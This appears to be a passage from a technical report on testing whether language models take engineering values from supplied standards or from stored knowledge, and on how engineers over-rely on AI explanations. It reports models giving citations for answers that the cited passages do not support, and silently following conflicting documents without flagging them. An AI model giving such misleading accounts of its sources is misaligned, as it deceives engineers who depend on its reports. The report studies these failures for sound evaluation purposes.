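| 71 | 3.31 million | It used stored knowledge, or another copy of the 71 in the prompt |
| 80 | 4.74 million | It used another row or stored knowledge, and the engineer needs a further test |
| 63, with a warning that the standard gives 71 | 2.32 million | It used the table and noticed the conflict |

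If the model's original answer was the incorrect 80, the engineer should change the 80 in the row for shorter attachments instead. If the answer changes to match, the model read the wrong row. If it stays at 80 whatever the table contains, the value probably came from stored knowledge.

The engineer has to change every copy of the value. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text. A model that read 2016 in the title looked as if it had relied on stored knowledge. Correcting this cut the measured rate for one model from 18.7% to 8.2%. In a design office, the original 71 could remain in a worked example, a file name or last year's calculation.

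#### How often stored knowledge overrides the documents

Abbas and colleagues measured how often six open-weight models kept to the original value when every copy had been changed. The rate was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion weights) and 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%, so size isn't the only factor.

These figures depend on how far the new value is from the true one. For two of the Qwen models, the rates were 4.6% and 8.5% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and rose to 16.3% and 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date may be showing good judgement. This is a reason to use 63 rather than 710 in the weld test, because 63 is a real fatigue category close to 71, while 710 would mainly test whether the model notices an absurd value.

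In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model's output gave the false value but included a warning that the source seemed wrong. The other models almost never did this. Such a warning is more useful to an engineer than an answer that follows either source without one.

Citations did not reveal when a model had used stored knowledge. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from stored knowledge carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. An automatic checker that judged whether the passages supported each claim also did no better than chance.

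Abbas and colleagues attribute the checker's failure to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from stored knowledge and then picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That explains why such a check fails in ordinary use, but not why it failed in this experiment, where the editing had removed the original value from every passage. The checker missed the contradiction, which a program that compared the numbers could have caught. In ordinary use, however, the stored and supplied values would often be the same, leaving no contradiction to detect.

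#### Detecting the source without changing it

Abbas and colleagues also looked for a way to detect when a model answered from stored knowledge, without editing the documents. The best signals, which compared the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages, scored about 0.79 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ContextCite, a published method that removes parts of the prompt and measures the effect, scored 0.507 on the one model the team tested it on.

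Even the best signals were too weak to act on, because relatively few answers came from stored knowledge. At most 45% of the flagged answers came from it, so most flags were false alarms. The signals also measure the knowledge a model has stored rather than the knowledge it used. One Qwen model could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them.

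Engineers are therefore better off running the substitution test itself, which requires one extra answer per value. If the stored and supplied values are both 71, the model may draw on both, and there may be no single answer to which one it used. The test does show which source the model uses when the values differ, which matters more for the next edition of the standard. Abbas and colleagues tested only numbers in factual questions, and they couldn't classify the new answer in roughly a fifth of cases.

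### When the document and the model disagree

Earlier studies disagreed about whether models usually rely on their stored knowledge or on a supplied document when the two conflict. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) cites one study in which models kept to their stored answers about 47% of the time, and another in which they followed the document about 96% of the time. He attributes the disagreement to the quality of the conflicting passages. The first study swapped names in existing text, leaving passages that no longer quite made sense, while the second used fluent new ones.

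His own experiment gave five models a sentence with a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film, and varied the situation. The table shows how often they adopted the false answer:

| Model | Document only | After the model had answered | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
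| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

The instruction made the largest difference. An engineer who wants the model to use a supplied table should say so and provide the table before asking for a category. If the model has already given an answer, a new conversation is safer because the model is more likely to defend that answer in the existing one.

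Models were also less likely to adopt a false value when the fact was well known. After answering, Claude adopted the false value for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects but only 71.7% of the best-known ones. If this carries over to engineering, a model would be more likely to follow a supplied fatigue category than an unusual value for the stiffness of steel, because the usual value appears in many textbooks. However, the questions were mostly about films and books, and each document was a single blunt sentence.

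In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used longer passages and found that telling a model to use only one source of knowledge didn't always stop the other from affecting its answers. When they told GPT-5.2 to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with an implausible contradictory passage than with one that matched its stored knowledge. When they told it to use only its own knowledge, a plausible contradictory passage reduced its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%, while an implausible one reduced it to 71.8%.

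Conflict had little effect on copying a sentence from the passage. The difference matters because some design tasks only require the model to copy a category from a row, while others require it to interpret a clause. The copying results are encouraging for the weld table, but an engineer shouldn't assume that a model that copies values faithfully will interpret clauses as faithfully.

Sun and colleagues also found that stored knowledge can bias a language model used as a judge. In one example, the task was to answer from a supplied passage that recommended motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o marked an answer that matched the passage as incorrect because the advice was harmful. An engineer who uses a second model to score substitution tests could have the same problem, because the "correct" answer in those tests is a false value. A short program that compares the numbers avoids it.

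A model told to follow the document will also follow a misprint in it. Ideally, it would use the supplied value and report that its stored answer differs. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that the most common response was instead "silent adoption", in which the model follows the conflicting document without mentioning the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models noted conflicts more often in their reasoning than in the explanation for the user, while Claude did the reverse. In all the models, responses that flagged a conflict tended to keep the stored answer. A design office could ask the model to list disagreements in a separate column, but it would have to test whether the model does so.

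### Missing sources and similar questions

A substitution test cannot reveal that a document is missing from the prompt. *Machine-interpretable Engineering Design Standards for Valve Specification* (2025) puts parts of several piping standards into a form that software can reason with. It points out that interpreting one standard often requires the content of others, and recommends explicit links between them. With such links, a program could list the documents a calculation needs and check which are missing from the prompt, without any insight into the model.

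A model may not use a document even when it is in the prompt. In the survey *Memory in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that models make poor use of evidence in the middle of long inputs. A model is therefore more likely to overlook a footnote halfway through a long standard than one near the beginning. The engineer can check by changing the footnote and seeing whether the answer changes.

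Records of the work can only partly show which knowledge a model used. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes a design tool whose log traces each released value back to the specification and the software calls that produced it. But the specification doesn't include the reasons for its own values, so the log would be complete even if the specification contained a wrong load.

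The engineer has to ask similar questions to find out whether a result holds for them. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model knows by rephrasing a question 20 ways, collecting 100 answers, and using statistical tests to decide whether the model has one consistent answer, several competing ones or no real preference. If a model without the table gives 71 in 52 of the 100 answers and 80 in the other 48, its stored knowledge is divided, and a single correct answer would be partly luck.

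This also makes a substitution test easier to interpret. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of programming questions, asks each question alone to establish the model's stored answer, then repeats it with a conflicting document. If the model never gives 71 without the table, a 71 with the table almost certainly came from the table. Results from Abbas and colleagues fit this reasoning. One Qwen model relied on stored knowledge for 13.2% of the claims it could answer without documents, but only 2.9% of those it couldn't.

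The test questions should differ in more than their wording. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces the familiar names and values in a document while keeping its structure and required reasoning. Each replacement is the same type of thing as the original, because swapping a school for a newspaper can leave a document that reads well but no longer makes sense. For welds, an engineer could vary the attachment length, the detail and the category while keeping each test table realistic.

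Even if a model follows the altered table in 60 out of 60 randomly chosen cases, its true failure rate could be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. On a bridge with 200 weld details, that means up to about ten categories could come from the model's stored knowledge instead of the table. An ordinary program that reads the table would be better for a task as simple as looking up a category.

### Searching the training text

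If the substitution test suggests that the model used stored knowledge, one way to look for the source is to search the training text for passages that match the answer. OLMoTrace, which Barez and colleagues describe in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, does this across trillions of tokens.

OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. A program can find a phrase by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeating with the other half. For a trillion positions, this takes about 40 steps. For each word of the model's answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passage starting at that word that also appears in the training text. It then discards any passage that lies inside a longer one and shows the training documents that contain the remaining passages.

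For the crane girder, the engineer would have a good lead if the model's sentence about weld attachments appeared word for word in a lecture handout based on an old edition. But the number 80 alone would match very many documents. A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the value from that document. A model that learned the value from a table could express it in words that appear nowhere in the training text.

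### Influence functions

Influence functions try to measure the effect of a training document even if the answer doesn't repeat its words. They estimate how the output would change if the document had counted slightly more in training. Barez and colleagues give the formula as

influence = −∇M(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, z is the training document and L is the model's error on it. M is the output of interest, such as the probability of the answer 80, and ∇ means the slope with respect to the weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, which describes how sharply that error curves around the trained weights.

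The formula follows from the fact that training ends at a minimum, where the slope of the total error is zero. If document z gets a little extra weight, the minimum moves, and the slope must be zero at the new point too. Solving for a small change shows that the model's weights move by −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ) per unit of extra weight on z. Multiplying this by the slope of M gives the change in the output.

To illustrate the estimate, suppose a model has a single weight, which is the category it outputs, and its training text consists of three documents, two with the value 71 and one with 80. If the error is half the squared difference, training settles on the average, 74. H is 1, and the slope of the error for the document with 80 is 74 − 80 = −6, so its influence is +6. Removing one of three documents corresponds to an extra weight of −1/3, so the formula predicts that the output will fall by 2, to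 72. Retraining without the document would actually give 71. The formula predicts the right direction but too small a fall, because removing a third of the training text is a large change. With many more documents, removing one would be a smaller change and the estimate would be closer.

Large networks cause more serious problems because training rarely ends exactly at a minimum and H may have no usable inverse. Researchers therefore replace H with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton matrix, and add a small constant along its diagonal to guarantee an inverse. The result estimates the effect of a small adjustment that keeps the weights and predictions close to their current values, rather than the effect of full retraining.

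The matrix is also enormous and would have about 3 × 10²² entries for GPT-3's 175 billion weights. An approximation called K-FAC treats layers separately and splits each layer's part of the matrix into two small factors. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about 280 trillion to 34 million. A refinement, EK-FAC, has made the method feasible for models with billions of weights.

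Other methods avoid the matrix altogether. TracIn uses copies of the model saved during training and adds up, over those copies,

learning rate × ∇L(test question) · ∇L(training document)

A positive total means learning from the document also reduced the error on the question. But the total covers only the saved copies, so it can leave out what happened between them. TRAK instead approximates the network as a linear model, compresses the slopes and averages the results over a few trained models.

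#### Whether the scores identify the right documents

Properly testing an influence score requires retraining the model without the document, which takes far too much computation for a large model. *dattri-LLM* (2026) ran such tests with sets of 50 training sequences on models of up to 7 billion weights, and found that more accurate estimates took longer to compute. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), BM25, a conventional keyword search, does better than the gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

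*Under the Influence* (2026) also notes that earlier evaluations on pretraining data didn't explicitly check that the high-scoring documents had the property that mattered. A document could score highly because it shares some other feature with the question. In the crane girder example, a page about girders could outrank the table that contains the 80. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. An auditor should therefore ask in advance which method will be used, and compare its results with those of a keyword search.

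These methods are more useful for finding candidate sources than for proving which one a model used. If the 80 is a blend of half a dozen bad copies, each copy may have only a small influence, and no single document is the source.

### Locating facts inside the network

Researchers have also tried to find where a network stores a fact. Zhang and colleagues describe a common view in which a transformer's feed-forward layers (MLPs) work like a key-value memory. In this view, the activity pattern representing a subject acts as a key, and the layer outputs information about that subject.

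If this is right, it should be possible to change one fact without retraining. ROME, an editing method, makes a small change to a middle layer, and a later method, MEMIT, can change tens of thousands of facts. In simplified form, if a layer with weights W responds to key k with Wk, the edit

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

makes it respond with v instead. The formula also shows how side effects arise, because any other key that overlaps with k gets a changed response too. An edit to the category for 70 mm attachments could therefore shift the answer for 90 mm ones. Zhang and colleagues report that repeated or large-scale edits readily cause unintended changes.

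A successful edit doesn't prove that the model normally takes the fact from that location, and it doesn't reveal which document the fact came from.

Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, studied how a model retrieves a fact. They distinguish routing, the information about which fact to fetch, from content, the fact itself. They asked which continent a country such as Kenya is in, without including the answer in the prompt. In a 36-layer Qwen model, they compared the activity for two countries, then removed the part associated with continents and a part associated with choosing between records in the prompt. They treated what remained as a candidate for routing.

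They then deleted or reversed this component in one layer and let the later layers run. As a control, they made random changes of the same size. Reversing the component changed both the answer and the continent information that formed later, so the component helped determine which fact the model retrieved. A probe could detect it in early layers before it had any such effect, so a model does not necessarily use everything a probe can find.

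A related experiment used questions that included two countries. In later layers, the answer depended less on one general routing signal but still depended on the content. Wei and colleagues call this a handoff, but it doesn't apply to all routing information, because the component for a specific pair of countries still had an effect in late layers. The pattern also varied between models. The routing and content stages partly overlapped in Gemma, and Llama had no sustained range of layers in which routing had an effect.

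The distinction could be useful for the crane girder. A routing error may mean the model looked up a short attachment instead of a 70 mm one, while a content error with correct routing may mean the stored table itself is faulty. Nobody has shown that the method can tell these errors apart for engineering tables, which are much more complicated than a list of countries on three continents.

A simpler idea is to look for attention heads that favour stored or supplied knowledge. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), earlier research found that such heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. An engineer therefore couldn't conclude that a model used its stored knowledge just because a "memory head" was active.

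### What users can check without the weights

Users of closed models can't use most of these methods because they can't see the weights, internal activity or training text. Even the detector that Abbas and colleagues tested needs the model's probabilities with and without the documents, and closed frontier models don't expose those probabilities. Open-weight models solve only part of the problem, because many developers publish the weights without the training text. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that crediting every use of a creator's data would require open training corpora.

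A supplier could run the internal methods for its customers, but the customers would have to trust its report. They can repeat questions and run substitution tests themselves. The table shows how far each method meets the five conditions.

| Method | Source exists and is current | Applies to this case | Output depended on it | Nothing relevant is missing | Holds for similar questions | Access needed |
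|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the cited source | Yes, if the engineer checks the edition | Yes, with engineering judgement | No | Partly, by following cross-references | No | The source |
| Substitution test | No | No, but it can expose use of the wrong row | Yes, for the value tested | Only for material in the prompt | If repeated on varied cases | Prompts and answers |
| Repeated questions without the source | No | No | No, but it shows what the model knows | No | Partly | Prompts and answers |
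| Verbatim tracing | Partly, by finding a document to check | No | No | No | No | Training text |
| Influence functions | Partly, by suggesting documents to check | No | An estimate | No | If repeated, at high cost | Weights and training text |
| Locating facts | No | No | Partly, but without identifying a document | No | If repeated, with results that vary by model | Weights and internal activity |

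## Experiments with people who receive explanations

Even a faithful explanation does not help if the engineer who reads it still accepts a wrong answer. To test whether explanations help people decide, researchers give them advice from a model, make sure that some of it is wrong, and count how much of it they accept.

### Counting wrong decisions

A full experiment compares people who work alone, people who see a model's output, and people who see the same output with an explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Under-reliance means rejecting outputs that are right.

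Total accuracy can hide an increase in over-reliance. Suppose a model assigns fatigue categories to the 200 weld details of a bridge and gets 20 wrong. Without explanations, an engineer accepts 171 of the 180 right categories and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, the engineer accepts 178 right ones and 16 wrong ones. The number of correct decisions rises from 179 to 182, but over-reliance, the share of wrong categories accepted, rises from 60% to 80%. This is worse for safety because accepted wrong categories stay in the calculation, while an engineer who rejects a right one loses only the few minutes it takes to look it up.

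### Explanations that persuade

Many early experiments used a model that was much better at the task than the participants. In one, people working alone spotted fake reviews 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0%, and people with the model's help 74.6%. Participants would have scored higher if anything had made them follow the model more often, so a higher score with explanations was poor evidence that the explanations had informed them.

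In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) paired people with a model of similar accuracy. Paid online crowd workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with about 100 people in each condition. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted reached 88%, which was not significantly different.

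The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The law questions are closer to engineering use because each explanation was a short argument written by a person. Well-written arguments for wrong answers evidently persuaded some people. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the model less.

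### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues thought that people in such experiments were being reasonable. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer without doing either. They tested this in five studies with 731 crowd workers, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time helped them. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

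The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50, because following a path is much easier than finding one. When the same path was written as "left, up, right", the benefit disappeared, and people did about as badly as with no explanation. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. For one group of 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody in that group accepted a wrong answer.

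A simple model captures the reasoning. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss to the person from accepting a wrong answer, t the time to redo the task and v the time to check the explanation, with everything in minutes. If a check always finds an error and the person then redoes the task, the average costs are

accept: pL

redo: t

check: v + pt

With p = 0.1, t = 10 and v = 2, checking and any redoing take 3 minutes in total on average, much less than the 10 minutes needed to redo the task every time. Checking is also better than accepting the answer if a mistake would lose the person more than 30 minutes. If the check itself takes 9.5 minutes, the total rises to 10.5 and the explanation is useless. An explanation therefore helps when checking it takes clearly less time than redoing the task and the person has enough reason to check.

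That reason weakens as models improve. With p = 0.01, checking is worthwhile only if the reviewer would lose more than 210 minutes from a mistake. L is the loss the reviewer expects to bear, which may be far smaller than the harm to people under the crane.

This account fits much of the earlier literature. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) tabulated 29 comparisons from recent studies and checked whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They did in all five comparisons where the explanation let people verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence had worked without any explanation. The split is clean enough to warrant some caution, because Fok and Weld were explaining results that were already published, and judging whether an explanation "enables verification" leaves some room for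 choice. The maze studies are better evidence because most of their hypotheses were registered in advance.

Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to whether a person accepts the right answers. This is correct for a single weld, because pointing to the right row is useful even if the model never used that row. But they accept that faithful explanations may help with debugging and with predicting how a model will generalise. Both matter once an engineer has found one wrong category.

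Every wrong answer to a maze came with a path that went through a wall, so a careful reader could always find the mistake. When a language model gives a wrong answer, its explanation may not reveal the mistake, even to a careful reader.

### Explanations written by language models

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented language model called Theta. The experiment varied what Theta's answers contained. Explanations that gave supporting details made people rely more on the answers, whether right or wrong. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for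 wrong answers did so.

The result for sources supports the engineers' request to click through from a diagram to a requirement. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that when people had no way to check answers, reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made them accept more of them, whether or not the answers were correct.

#### Planted errors in the reasoning

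Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, examined whether people notice flaws in the reasoning itself. They recruited 800 workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Each of the 400 situations had one verdict that matched its label in a published test set and one that contradicted it.

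To plant the errors, the researchers started with reasoning that another model and two human annotators had checked for flaws. They then chose a sentence that the verdict depended on. For an omission, they deleted the sentence and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote it to contradict its original main point. For a hallucination, they inserted a detail found in neither the picture nor the text. Annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases. The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "appears" in a hedged version and "definitely" and "without doubt" in a confident one.

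Workers said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7:

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 60% of workers missed the omissions. Since 15.5% reported errors in sound reasoning, some of those counted as finding an omission were probably objecting to something else. Workers who missed an error of any kind gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, compared with 3.30 and 1.99 among those who found one. The ratings from workers who missed an error were nearly the same as those for sound reasoning. In 27.5% of the omission cases, the worker missed the error and rated agreement or trust at least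 5, about twice the share for contradictions (14.5%) and hallucinations (13.0%).

Confident wording made people less critical. They reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. The confidence intervals overlap, but the effect of confident wording was statistically significant after controlling for error type and situation. Trust hardly differed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively. A design office could reasonably instruct its model to avoid words like "clearly", though the improvement would be small.

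When the verdict matched the test set's label, 4% of workers in Park and colleagues' experiment reported an error in sound reasoning and 55% reported one in contradictory reasoning, a gap of 51 points. When it didn't match, the figures were 27% and 82%, a gap of 55 points. These results suggest that a verdict that seemed wrong made people more likely to report errors, but hardly better at telling good reasoning from bad. This differs slightly from Park and colleagues' own conclusion that people often overlook flaws when they agree with the verdict.

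The experiment has clear limits as evidence about engineering. Moral questions have no standard to look up, and some omissions may have seemed too obvious to mention. The workers also knew to look for errors because the first question asked about them. An engineer skimming a long hazard analysis might well notice fewer errors. The study also did not test whether anyone would act on the verdicts.

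Still, the difficulty of spotting omissions probably carries over, since a reader has to think of the missing item without a cue. Copilot's fault tree for EDF, for example, omitted one pair of failures. Omissions were also the most common error in real reasoning from six models. A second model can help find them, depending on the prompt. It found 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when given a list of error types, with false alarms on 20% of sound reasoning in both cases. With a prompt aimed at omissions, it found 90% but also flagged half of the sound reasoning. That many false alarms may be acceptable in a hazard analysis.

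### Factory workers, pilots and controllers

Experiments that give professionals a realistic task produce mixed results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had Siemens factory workers inspect 200 images of electronic products for defects. All the workers saw an AI's quality score, and some also saw a heat map of where the defect might be. The heat map raised balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Workers who saw it took no longer and overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers who saw only the score.

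The same researchers asked 113 radiologists to look for lung lesions in X-rays. Heat maps again improved balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%. But radiologists with heat maps overruled only 50.8% of wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without. Their accuracy improved because they followed correct predictions more often. Hatherley and colleagues cite this trial in their defence of post-hoc explanations as evidence that explanations help experts overrule a wrong AI, but the explanations had that effect only on the factory workers.

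A likely reason for the difference is that factory workers could check the marked spots more easily than radiologists could. The workers could compare each spot with a reference image of a faultless product. Radiologists had no such image, and they can't tell from location alone whether a faint shadow is a lesion.

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 32 airline pilots use one of four versions of a system that helps choose an alternative airport, with eight pilots per version, in a flight simulator. In the hardest scenario, a power cut closes Hamburg airport. Nearby Hanover looks suitable, but other diverted flights are filling it up, and the system doesn't consider traffic. One of the eight pilots given a plain table of airports chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, compared with six of the eight given recommendations plus yellow and red marks for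 criteria that an airport barely met or failed.

No group saw the recommendations without the marks, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. In the version with marks but no recommendations, four of eight pilots made the mistake, but the group was too small to rule out chance. One of the pilots said that a red mark against slightly wet runways elsewhere had made Hanover look better, even though those runways were fine. The researchers had told every pilot that the AI ignored anything missing from the table. The colours showed the system's criteria accurately, but most of the pilots who had recommendations still didn't account for the missing criterion.

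Air traffic controllers found transparency more useful in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, by Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026). They watched two computer agents direct simulated traffic and commented aloud. The display circled the aircraft that each agent treated as a constraint on its plan. In one case, an agent planned around the risk that a faster aircraft would catch up with a slower one. The controllers concluded that the agent was too cautious, because the speeds differed by only 12 knots. At that difference, the faster aircraft takes 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles, the minimum horizontal separation.

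Controllers already know which aircraft matter, so checking the circles takes them little effort. They found it harder to interpret the agent that showed complete plans for many aircraft. The findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues don't report how often controllers would have accepted right or wrong instructions. One agent followed fixed rules and the other used optimisation, so neither was as opaque as a language model.

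An experiment on drone security did count the decisions. For *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with experience of AI and divided them equally among three conditions. They reviewed 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks, six of which the AI had judged wrongly. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another had a dashboard of explanations, and another could question a chatbot that put the same evidence into prose. Participants decided once before using the interface and again afterwards:

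| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched from a wrong first answer to right advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final decision correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations improved accuracy, but someone who accepted every AI verdict would have scored 70%, and the chatbot group did barely better than that. When participants in that group had first been right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their own answer about nine times in ten. This should concern design offices, where people usually question language models through a chat window.

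### What crowd workers and students can show

Much of the evidence comes from people who are not practising engineers. The participants in the experiments on reviews, mazes and planted errors were crowd workers. Even in *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study set in a simulated chemical-plant control room, the four groups of 23 were mainly master's students in chemical engineering. Experiments with such participants can show that an effect exists, such as the benefit of an easy check, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many wrong outputs an experienced engineer would accept, because the participants have less knowledge to check against and no professional liability.

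Experts may be better at rejecting wrong AI suggestions, but not reliably. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, crowd workers accepted 75.5% of wrong AI suggestions and practising tutors accepted 66.0% when both saw only the AI's label. When the AI added written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The pilots were also professionals, and most of those who received recommendations missed the traffic.

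None of these experiments had engineers review a calculation or hazard analysis written by a language model. The closest evidence on engineers' habits is a survey, *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model Use Among Software Engineers* (2026). Most respondents rejected the idea of deploying model-written code without review, but many asked a model before consulting documentation or colleagues. The survey didn't measure how many errors respondents would catch in review.

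### Trust is not correct reliance

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from correct reliance, which is a pattern of decisions. It records both what people report and how often they use the AI's predictions. Many studies use only questionnaires. For example, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial tasks, asked participants how willing they were to rely on the system in future but didn't track which pieces of advice they accepted.

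Trust scores do not always reflect large differences in behaviour. In the drone experiment, average trust was 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chatbot, but people using the dashboard kept their correct answers against wrong advice more than twice as often. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which explanations that gave no insight into a recommendation led to similar levels of reported trust as real ones.

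*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) measured how connected people felt to an AI, including how far they trusted it. People with higher scores tended to make more correct decisions overall (correlation 0.26) but also to over-rely on the AI by accepting wrong advice (correlation 0.22), so a high score is ambiguous. The score accounted for only about 5% of the variation in over-reliance (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

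Popularity can even be a misleading sign of how well a design works. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that made people think before they could see the AI's explanation, for instance by making them wait. This reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct advice. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, which seems to further weaken EASA's suggestion that users who trust a system might need less detailed explanations.

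A company that wants evidence about its own engineers could plant errors in realistic documents and count how many the engineers miss, with and without explanations. If ten engineers each review a sheet with 20 planted errors, there are 200 chances to catch one. Some of the errors should be omissions, such as a missing load case or an unlisted hazard, because a trial with only wrong numbers would overstate how well the reviewers catch errors.

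## Safety cases when the explanation is incomplete

A trial with planted errors measures how often a company's engineers miss a model's mistakes. Someone then has to argue that this rate is low enough for a crane or a bridge. Engineers make this argument in a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.

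A common layout has three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and evidence is something that establishes facts, such as test results or a signed record of a check. An argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Suppose a language model has drafted the fatigue sheet for the bridge with 200 weld details. The engineer's safety case might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Does it require an explanation of the model? |
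|---|---|---|
| Every category matches the standard | A second engineer looks up all 200 in the printed tables | No |
| The sheet lists every weld that carries repeated loads | A comparison with the drawings | No |
| The stress ranges are right | A separate stress analysis | No |
| The model will do as well on the next bridge | Tests on similar sheets, and evidence of which source the model uses | Partly |

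If the first three claims are true and the arithmetic is correct, the calculated lives are right whatever happened inside the model. The engineer can sign this sheet without the fourth claim, but will have to repeat all the checks for the next bridge.

Lee and colleagues point out that conventional safety cases rely on a precise specification, known failure modes and a design that stays fixed after approval. Generative models undermine all three. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and suppliers can update it without telling the company that uses it. There is also often no agreed right answer to test against, so companies argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces.

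Updates are the easiest of these problems to manage. A design office can run an open-weight model that it controls, or record the version and repeat its tests after each change. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends assessing the impact of each change to decide how much retesting it needs. The "no worse" argument is harder because it requires knowing how often engineers make the same mistakes without the model. ONR notes that real-world data for such comparisons are often limited.

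### Explanations as leads and as evidence

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) examines where explanations could support certification. Engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, including Airbus, SNCF and Renault, helped write the white paper. The paper covers supervised learning, but its account of who needs an explanation, and when, also applies to design tools.

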